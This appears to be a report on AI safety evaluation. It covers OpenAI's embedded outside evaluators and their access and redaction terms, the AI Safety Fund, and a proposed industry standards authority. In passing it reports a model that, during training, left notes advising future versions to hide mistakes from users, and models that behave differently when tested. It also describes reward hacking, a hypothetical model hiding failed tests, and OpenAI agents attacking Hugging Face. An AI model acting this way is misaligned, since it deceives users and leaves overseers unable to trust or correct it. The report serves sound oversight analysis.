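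There is some reason to doubt the first claim. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo Research and OpenAI had also found that models may behave differently when tested, so a test of the finished model could miss a problem visible in its training records. Apollo has argued for this reason that outsiders should examine the training itself, including saved copies of the unfinished model and the developer's response to warning signs. The argument seems right, though Apollo plans to do such work and so gains if developers accept it.

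METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. METR will receive samples of saved models, records of their attempts at tasks, and the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. The two have also provisionally agreed on a second, broader test of the monitoring system but have not settled what it will cover.

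Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating). Apollo and METR will instead look for dangerous behaviour directly. Transluce's work could be more useful in the long run, because OpenAI will still be using its tests after the evaluators have left.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which means working out what a model is doing from its internal activity. It will use its own software to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

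| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Look for models that covertly resist control | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run | Assess OpenAI's own alignment tests | Help monitor and debug training |
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Team size | Six | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Samples of models and records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Internal models and systems, through Goodfire's software |
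| Payment or credits | OpenAI supplies computing and tools, but any fee is unclear | No fee, under METR's general policy | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Publication | Two reports, which OpenAI can ask to redact | Unclear | One report, which OpenAI can ask to redact, with no results on internal-only models | Some findings as the work goes on |

### Who pays for the work

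Transluce has been the most open about money. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI will pay for the computing and lend Transluce devices and office space. METR's refusal of company money also applies to its agreement with OpenAI.

It is less clear what Apollo and Goodfire receive. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) set out the company's general approach to outside testing. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, summarised the policy as allowing direct funding or subsidised computing, neither of which depends on the results. If that summary is accurate, the policy would allow Apollo to take a fee, and readers of Apollo's reports should know whether it does.

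An evaluator that refuses a fee has to find the money for salaries elsewhere. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, four months of work by six researchers costs $600,000. A large evaluator like METR can cover that with donations, but a small one might have to take the fee or turn down the work. A pooled fund could pay the salaries instead, and OpenAI would have no say in whether the evaluator could afford to do another evaluation.

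Goodfire has the most complicated relationship with OpenAI. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz, who relayed the report, thinks the new agreement looks much like contract work. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But Goodfire could still sell its software, or itself, to OpenAI, which gives it a reason not to embarrass OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to engineering help than to an outside check, and the public should give it less weight than the other three assessments.

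### How Apollo's publication rules work

Apollo will write two public reports, one about training and one about the other three claims. It will reach its own conclusions, but OpenAI can restrict both the evidence Apollo sees and the evidence Apollo publishes.

The first restriction limits Apollo's access to the agreed claims, models and periods. Even within those limits, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. According to UA.News, OpenAI agreed not to withhold information just because it might make the company look bad.

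Once Apollo has a draft, OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

A stricter rule covers anything Apollo learns from talking to OpenAI's staff. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

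#### A finding that OpenAI would not like

In a hypothetical case, Apollo reads 4,000 records from a training run and finds that the model hid a failed test in 120 of them (3%). The training process still rewarded the model in 90 of those cases. An approved OpenAI engineer then tells Apollo that her team noticed this in August and decided to continue the run.

The finding falls within Apollo's first claim, so Apollo can pursue it as long as OpenAI agreed to open that run. Apollo can then publish its conclusion that training rewarded the model for hiding failures. If OpenAI considers them confidential, it may ask Apollo to remove the quoted records, the description of how the rewards worked and perhaps the figure of 3%. Readers would then learn of the problem but might not be able to tell how common it was.

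The engineer's remark is more damaging, because it concerns what OpenAI knew and did. Apollo can't publish it on her word alone. What readers learn depends on whether OpenAI confirms it and whether Apollo can find other evidence.

| What happens next | What readers learn |
|---|---|
| OpenAI confirms the engineer's account | OpenAI knew about the problem in August and continued the run |
| OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds an alert from August in the monitoring records | The monitoring software flagged the behaviour in August, unless OpenAI has the date redacted |
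| OpenAI declines, and Apollo finds no record | OpenAI refused to confirm something, and Apollo's conclusions are less certain as a result |

Even with the alert, Apollo could prove less than the engineer told it, because an alert shows that software detected the behaviour but not that anyone read the alert or chose to ignore it. If there is no record, the value of the report depends on how precisely Apollo can describe the statement that OpenAI refused to confirm. Readers would get a strong hint from "OpenAI would not say when it first learned of the problem" but learn almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one attestation".

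There is a reasonable case for requiring attestation. The engineer may have misremembered the month, or she may not know that another team fixed the problem a week later. Without the rule, staff might also refuse to speak freely because a casual remark could be published. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over evidence of who knew about a problem and what they decided to do, which is the evidence outsiders are least likely to get in any other way.

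The promise not to redact a finding for being unfavourable is also weaker than it sounds. The most damaging evidence about an unreleased model will usually be confidential too, so OpenAI can nearly always give an acceptable reason for removing it. When OpenAI cut most of METR's quotations from the Hugging Face report, it cited intellectual property, and outsiders can't check whether it had other reasons. Apollo's right to describe a redaction's effect is therefore more useful than this promise, because Apollo can use it without proving OpenAI's motive.

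### Results that Transluce must keep private

Transluce has editorial control of its report, and OpenAI can see the report early and ask for redactions, much as with Apollo. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

This could hide the most important part of the assessment. Suppose OpenAI's tests catch 90% of the deceptive answers from a released model but only 60% of those from a more capable internal one. Transluce could publish the first figure but not the second. Readers would think the tests work well and wouldn't know that they are less effective on the more capable model.

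Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee would see both figures and could ask the company's executives to explain the difference. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee if its contact at OpenAI and the company's executives don't settle them. This appeal is better than none, but the board belongs to the same organisation, and the agreement doesn't require the committee to tell the public what it decides.

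OpenAI has some good reasons for the ban. Results about an unreleased model could show competitors how capable it is and roughly when to expect it. These reasons mostly disappear once the model is released, so OpenAI could let Transluce publish the results that day. For models it never releases, OpenAI could end the ban after a set period.

Transluce has negotiated one right that deserves copying. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. OpenAI can still refuse, but its refusals will be public. METR seems to have gotten its third visit in the Hugging Face investigation through similar pressure.

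### Working inside OpenAI

OpenAI must review and approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a company could also use a vague security concern to keep out a researcher who had criticised it. Transluce could reduce this risk by publishing how many people OpenAI turned down and the category of reason it gave for each.

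The evaluators will remain employees of their own organisations, so OpenAI can't dismiss them, though it can presumably remove them from its premises. Transluce's staff will work on devices that OpenAI provides. In the summer pilot, the METR and Redwood researchers also used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site. These arrangements protect OpenAI's secrets, and Reuters has reported that AI companies worry about evaluators carrying information to rivals. But a company can usually see what people do on devices it manages, so an evaluator searching for evidence of a cover-up has to consider that OpenAI could be watching, even though it may never look.

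The rules on conversations are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the evaluators, they have to involve the company before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to talk to people not yet on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

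She also pointed out that none of them can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. Access to it would help with the kind of fact that the attestation rule makes hard to publish. If the engineer in the earlier example had written to a colleague in August about the hidden failures, her message would prove what she said, and Apollo would not need OpenAI to confirm it.

These rules make it risky for an employee to raise a concern. Someone outside the approved list can't speak to Apollo in confidence, because Apollo has to tell the company. Even someone on the list may be easy to identify. If OpenAI has approved eight people and only two of them worked on the training run, a request to confirm a statement about that run points to one of the two.

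Besides drawing out confessions, conversations with staff can help evaluators find the relevant material. METR will have far more material from the reinforcement learning run than its own staff can read, as it did in August. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the Hugging Face investigation, wrote afterwards that the AI agents that analysed its transcripts had produced output that was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes this as a reason to doubt the earlier investigation. It is also a reason to let evaluators question the engineers who ran the training, since an engineer could tell them in a few minutes where to look.

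The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period requires someone to wait before taking a job that would create a conflict of interest. It could apply to jobs at OpenAI, which would reduce the worry that evaluators go easy on a company they hope to join. It could also apply to jobs at OpenAI's competitors, which would protect OpenAI's secrets but make the work less attractive to the researchers that METR and others already struggle to hire.

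### The dismissals

OpenAI's staff had another reason to be careful about what they told outsiders. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn who had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. The apparent reason was that they had shared information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. Mowshowitz does not claim to know whether OpenAI was justified.

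One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements in their access to safety information. Altman had already promised them the same access as employees, so Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He wrote that nobody had a good answer.

All three publicly criticised the November terms. They see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They may judge OpenAI harshly because they have just lost their jobs, but they also know more than most critics about how it works with evaluators, and Balesni's account of the negotiations fits the terms OpenAI later announced.

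A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and that may be what happened here. Either way, employees who don't know exactly what the three researchers did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and will probably say less than the rules allow. OpenAI could help by publishing a list of subjects that approved staff can discuss with evaluators without risking their jobs, which it could do without revealing anything about the three cases.

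### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

The November agreements do not provide employee-level access. Transluce, one of the evaluators, describes its access as "not comparable" to that standard. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR covers less than METR had proposed.

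"Employee-level" is a vague standard, because a company doesn't show every employee everything. But nearly any reading of it would include using the messaging system and being able to ask colleagues questions. Transluce also has only six weeks, which is less time than most employees stay, and that period includes Christmas and New Year, when some of the people it needs may be away.

Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and keeps its commitments, which he regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. This gap is serious because the evaluators might show that a model tried to deceive its users and that the monitoring missed it, without asking whether OpenAI had promised to stop training when that happened. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI connected the agreements to its commitments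 under the voluntary White House accord. OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was retreating from that promise, though he hoped he was wrong.

Dividing the work between four organisations also makes it harder to connect their findings, because each evaluator has different terms and sees a different part of OpenAI. A record from METR's training run might explain a strange result in Transluce's assessment, but neither would know this unless OpenAI let them share information. An employee who could see both would be more likely to make the connection.

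Mother Jones went further and argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the evaluators examine. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but its description of the terms matches what the evaluators have published. Its standard is fair for an official investigation but harder to apply to a voluntary arrangement, because an evaluator that demanded full control would probably get no access.

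The best argument for the agreements is that OpenAI's terms have been improving. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. In the summer pilot, the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions. Apollo can now publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes and explain what is missing, and Transluce can list the requests that OpenAI refused. OpenAI made these gains in less than six months without any law requiring them.

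The evaluators will also have much more time. Apollo's six researchers will have about 500 working days at OpenAI in total, compared with 18 for the three people who spent six days each on the Hugging Face investigation. The evaluators will be able to follow up on a strange result, write a new test and ask for more data.

OpenAI also argues that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluation yet, and it told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover more models and show how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions. That would begin to answer Mowshowitz's objection about commitments, but the two have not settled the details and could still drop the plan.

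Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the METR agreement extremely narrow but thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step. That seems right if a second step follows. OpenAI could make it easier to judge whether one will by setting dates for the access it has not yet granted, starting with Slack and unrestricted conversations with staff. Without dates, it can call any level of access a first phase indefinitely.

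Within three weeks of the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the access had become narrower. It quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", and added that Apollo considered the limits too tight for a credible embedded assessment. In November, Apollo had called the pilot an ambitious first step. EconoTimes is a minor financial news site, so its account needs confirmation from Apollo's own reports.

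If Meinke is right, Apollo may not be able to test most of its four claims. Suppose OpenAI trains a model in five stages, and one of them teaches the model to hide its mistakes. An evaluator shown one stage at random has a one in five chance of seeing that stage. If OpenAI picks the stage and already suspects where the problem is, it can make that chance zero. A clean result would then provide very little information about the model. Apollo's agreement lets it list the questions it could not assess, so its first report should show how much of the training it saw and who chose that part.

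## Industry funds and the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI negotiated separately with each of its four evaluators in 2026, and the terms differed. Developers can also pay jointly for one body that serves them all. Four companies did this on a small scale in 2023, when they set up the AI Safety Fund to award research grants. Three of the four have since begun planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would write safety standards for the companies that fund it.

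### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the companies and four philanthropic partners committed over $10 million. The partners were Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, and the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations.

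The Forum reported only a combined total for all eight contributors, so the companies' share is unclear. If they supplied half of $10 million, they paid an average of $1.25 million each. OpenAI later gave six times that average to the Alignment Project.

Earlier in 2023, the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. The Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise.

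The fund has made two rounds of grants. In April 2024 it invited the first recipients to work on new ways of testing models. It opened the second round to competition, with calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content such as fake video. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, lists 11 recipients chosen from over 100 applicants. They had received more than $5 million in total, and the average grant was about $455,000.

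If the fund's total was close to $10 million, less than $5 million was left for the first round, running costs and all future grants. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research.

### Who chose the grants

The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund at first, with support from an advisory committee of independent experts, experienced grant-makers and experts from AI companies. The Forum did not say in its launch announcement whether the company experts would vote on grants or only give advice. Meridian said in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) that it would draw on the technical expertise of the Forum's member companies. This could help, since a company's engineers may know whether a proposed test would reveal anything new, but they may also see which proposals could embarrass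 their employer.

Meridian partly separated the funders from the grants. AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for cybersecurity research, stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticism of them would not disqualify an applicant. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy and could read the grant agreement before applying. The fund preferred open release of results, with exceptions for dangerous or private material. The call for research on AI agents, also titled AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), had the same rules on independence and openness. Researchers therefore knew more about their conditions in advance than users of most commercial credit programmes do.

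These rules protect a critical proposal once it reaches the reviewers, but the choice of topics can discourage researchers from writing one. The cybersecurity and agent calls listed many technical problems, such as measuring whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks, but neither listed research on whether developers keep their safety promises. Both welcomed other relevant topics, but a researcher with a few weeks to write a proposal will usually choose one on the list.

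The fund also pays only for research on deployed models, those that companies have already released, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This helps researchers stay independent, because they can usually get such models as ordinary customers, without a developer's special permission. But their findings come too late to affect the original decision to release the model.

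The separation weakened in 2025. Meridian announced in June that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In a notice about the transfer, preserved in an unofficial copy of its old website, the AI Safety Fund praised the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers". That connection may help the Forum choose useful research, but it is also the reason to have an outside administrator.

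It is unclear who chose the 11 recipients announced that December. The deadlines for the cybersecurity and agent calls passed in January 2025, months before Meridian announced its closure, so Meridian may have done much of the reviewing. The Forum described the process only as rigorous.

Two of the recipients, Apollo Research and SecureBio, also test developers' models. A pooled fund gives them some protection, because OpenAI cannot end a grant on its own if Apollo criticises an OpenAI model. But Apollo's next application would go to a fund run by an industry body that OpenAI helped to found. Pooling gives evaluators less protection when all the funders share an interest, such as avoiding public alarm or new laws.

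There is no sign that the Forum has rejected a proposal for being critical. It could make this easier to check by giving the final decision to reviewers who don't work for its members and publishing the reviewers' names.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a planned body

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, made a much larger proposal in July 2026. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), he wanted an American-led standards body that would test frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerages.

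FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency. Hassabis wrote that funding for the proposed AI standards body "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. His reason was that the body would have to attract excellent engineers and pay for large-scale testing. Both are expensive, and the companies compete for the same people and computers.

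On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three wanted to launch a body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The companies originally wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it took further action, according to Li's (李) *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report.

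None of the three companies appeared to have announced a launch by early December. In Dublin on 14 October, Hassabis was still arguing for a standards body, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). He had stopped running Google's AI work in August to spend more time on policy but remained Google DeepMind's chair, as The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported on 4 December.

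### What the Authority would do and who might lead it

Most of what is known about the plans comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. They expect the Authority to support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify how companies should keep their existing safety promises. This could be useful because a promise to test a model "thoroughly" means little until someone defines which tests count.

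The working group has not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some, but people in the industry doubt that it has enough money and expertise. The choice would greatly affect the Authority's budget. A body that only writes standards and certifies auditors might need a few dozen staff, but one that tests every leading model would need engineers, large amounts of computing power and access to unreleased models.

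The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). They have also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden, about heading the body. Li adds that the people discussed for senior posts include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, a venture capitalist. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

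Two possible scientific advisers have closer ties to AI testing. Beth Barnes runs METR, which refuses fees from AI companies. If she advised the Authority, which those companies would fund, METR would need to explain how its policy applied to her, especially if the Authority paid her or certified evaluators such as METR. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He knows the subject well, but he would have to recuse himself from decisions about OpenAI, and perhaps from decisions about how the Authority and the Center divide their work.

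### How FINRA gets its money and who supervises it

FINRA is a private nonprofit that regulates more than 3,000 brokerages. Membership is compulsory in practice because the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one that serves ordinary brokerages. A firm that dislikes the rules or fees can't leave without giving up most of its business.

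Most of FINRA's money comes from the firms it regulates. Each firm pays a yearly fee based on its revenue, with a minimum for the smallest firms, and further fees based on its trading and its number of registered staff. FINRA also charges for services such as registering brokers and reviewing share offerings.

FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it, and can bar individuals from the industry. A regulator that relied on income from fines would have a reason to punish more firms, so FINRA's policy is to ignore fines when it sets staff pay, and to use the money for purposes such as one-off projects, investor education and reserves.

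The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, inspects its work, and can overturn its punishments on appeal. FINRA can usually introduce new fees without waiting for approval, but the SEC can suspend them. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

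| Feature | FINRA | The planned Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Members' fees, based largely on revenue and activity | Probably from industry, but with no published formula |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokerages | Undecided, and no law requires a company to join |
| Punishments | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Government oversight | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | None planned |

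So far, the Authority resembles FINRA mainly in who would pay for it. It lacks the features that allow FINRA to act against the firms that fund it. A brokerage expelled from FINRA loses most of its business, but an AI company expelled from a voluntary body could keep selling its models. It could also resign first and say the standards were out of date.

The Authority would also start with perhaps three members, whereas FINRA has 3,000 and can punish one without risking much of its income. Each of the Authority's members would know that a strict decision about a competitor could set a precedent for its own next model.

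In July 2026, a federal supervisor for the Authority still seemed possible. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested then that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator similar to FINRA, and that its effectiveness would depend on design choices people were already making. By late September, the companies were planning to go ahead without the government, which would leave the Authority without federal supervision, the part of the FINRA model that is hardest to replace.

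A voluntary body can still bind its members by contract. Each company could deposit $100 million with the Authority and agree to forfeit the money if it released a model without the required tests. A court could enforce that agreement without a new law. Large customers could also refuse to buy models that the Authority had not approved, which would make leaving the Authority expensive. No reports indicate that the companies are considering either idea.

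### Equal fees or fees by revenue

The companies have not published a fee formula, and the formula could determine which firms can join. Suppose the Authority costs $100 million a year and has four members, with annual revenues of $50 billion, $30 billion, $19 billion and $1 billion. They could split the cost equally, share it in proportion to revenue, or each pay a flat $2 million and share the rest in proportion to revenue.

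| Firm | Revenue | Equal fees | Fees by revenue | Flat $2 million, rest by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $25 million | $50 million | $48 million |
| B | $30 billion | $25 million | $30 million | $29.6 million |
| C | $19 billion | $25 million | $19 million | $19.5 million |
| D | $1 billion | $25 million | $1 million | $2.9 million |

With equal fees, firm D pays 2.5% of its revenue, 50 times firm A's share of 0.05%. D might stay out for that reason alone. If customers then came to expect the Authority's approval, the fee would help the large firms against a small competitor, even if nobody intended that. If fees were proportional to revenue, every firm would pay 0.1%.

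Firm A would save $25 million by insisting on equal fees, only 0.05% of its $50 billion in revenue. It would probably care more about control, and could argue that a firm paying half the budget should have half the votes.

Suppose the firms agree to this, so that each has one vote for every $1 million it pays under the revenue formula, and a decision needs 51 of the 100 votes. Firm A can block anything, because the other three have only 50 votes between them. It can also pass anything with the support of one other firm. Firm D's single vote is enough, so D has the same voting power as B, which pays 30 times as much. B and C would have good reason to object.

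Giving each firm one vote prevents this but doesn't make the firms equally powerful. If A lost a vote and left, the Authority would lose half its income, and the remaining firms would have to pay twice as much to replace it. A could get its way by mentioning that it might leave. FINRA's compulsory membership removes most of that threat. A voluntary body could reduce it by requiring two years' notice before a member stops paying, or by collecting a reserve at the start.

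FINRA also separates votes from fees. Small, medium-sized and large firms elect their own board members, and members from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside. If the four AI firms had one seat each on a board of nine, the five outside members could outvote them. The firms would then have a strong interest in who appointed the outside members, so someone else should appoint them.

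Revenue is also hard to define for an AI company. Google earns most of its money from advertising. If all of its revenue counted, it could pay for most of the Authority, but if only AI revenue counted, Google would have to decide how much of its search income came from AI. Revenue is a poor guide to danger as well, since a small firm can build a model that is good at hacking.

Charging for each test would match fees more closely to the work, but it would give firms a reason to submit fewer models. Firms would not have this incentive if they shared the cost according to revenue and every model above a set capability level were tested at no extra charge.

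### The charge that the companies are forming a cartel

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reported that he agreed AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these companies and would gain from rules that burden small firms less, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

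Standards can exclude competitors even when the membership fee is fair. Suppose the Authority requires an audit that costs $5 million for each new model. That is 0.01% of revenue for a firm with $50 billion in revenue, 0.5% for one with $1 billion, and 10% for a start-up with $50 million. A rule could also exclude a whole type of developer without mentioning it. If every company had to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, a developer that publishes its model's weights could not comply, because it can't recall downloaded copies. Such a rule has a real safety reason, so it would be hard to tell whether the people who wrote it were protecting the public or themselves.

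Li reports that the first assessments are unlikely to cover Meta or the many developers of open models, and that the standards would apply to them only if their models became capable enough. A start-up with a weak model would therefore not have to pay for an audit. But the Authority would set the capability threshold, and a developer that later crossed it would have to follow standards that its larger competitors had written. Some people in the industry already worry that open-model developers will struggle to take part in writing the standards.

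The companies could address much of the criticism by publishing draft standards for comment, reserving board seats for small and open-model developers, and letting people outside the industry set the threshold. If they refused all three, Gomez's description would look much more accurate.

### Antitrust law

The companies also face a legal risk under the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts often accept joint technical standards because they help customers, but the courts also look at how the members agreed on them.

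In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to block a proposal to allow plastic conduit in a private electrical code that many states adopted as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, paid for them to attend its annual meeting, and defeated the proposal by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt this campaign from antitrust law. An AI company that bought extra influence over the Authority to shut out a competitor could face a similar claim.

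Government supervision can help protect self-regulation from antitrust claims. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their telephone lines to two outside brokers without giving the brokers a hearing. The Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court rejected a claim about fixed commissions because the SEC supervised them. If the three companies went ahead without the government, they would lose an argument that has protected self-regulation in finance.

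The antitrust risk depends on what the Authority does. A common form for reporting safety incidents restricts nobody's sales, but an agreement to delay new models looks much more like competitors agreeing to sell less. Hassabis's idea that the body could slow the industry is therefore the hardest to carry out legally. The companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge their plan, but a favourable answer would not prevent a competitor from suing. Congress could provide firmer protection by passing an exemption that includes a public supervisor.

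### Meta's refusal

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, ETV Bharat reported. Nvidia's Jensen Huang similarly calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves, and says that regulation could slow innovation.

It is reasonable to want a variety of tests, because if every developer relied on one set, a flaw in it could hide the same danger in every model. The Authority could avoid this by setting minimum standards and certifying several evaluators that use different methods.

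Leaving each company to judge its own products does not protect outsiders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, much of the harm fell on a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Self-assessment also leaves customers with results they can't compare, because each developer chooses its own tests and sets its own passing standard.

Without Meta, the Authority would lack a rich member, and Meta could still use any published standards for free. According to Li, public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang helped stall the White House order that would have involved the government. Their objection to regulation may therefore have left the three companies with a body that has less public oversight and gives competitors such as Meta less say.

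Other critics think self-regulation is too lenient on the companies. Stan reports that Bill Gates called it insufficient for AI. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create institutions to answer public worries about risk. The AI Safety Fund's history partly supports this doubt, since the companies presented the fund as part of fulfilling a promise to the White House and then let it come under their own industry body. The three companies could best answer these critics by funding the Authority several years in advance and signing a contract that lets it delay their models.

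## Who pays and who answers when governments ask for audits

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI without a government supervisor, but governments made their own demands in 2026. Six companies promised the White House to use outside auditors. Illinois required yearly audits, California set rules for the auditors, and the European Union gained the power to fine developers that refuse to let officials test their models. Under the three American arrangements, the developer still chooses its auditor and will normally pay for the work. The arrangements differ mainly in who sees the audit report and what can happen if it is bad.

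### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) on 29 September 2026. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the text at length, each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, use "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee receive the reports.

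Under the accord, the company chooses the auditor. The accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of its four promises covers who pays, so the company presumably will. They also don't require a company to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government.

The auditor tests whether the company's controls operate "as intended", so the result depends on the standard the company set for itself. If a developer designs its monitoring software to check 1% of what its agents do, and it does so, the auditor can truthfully report that the software operates as intended.

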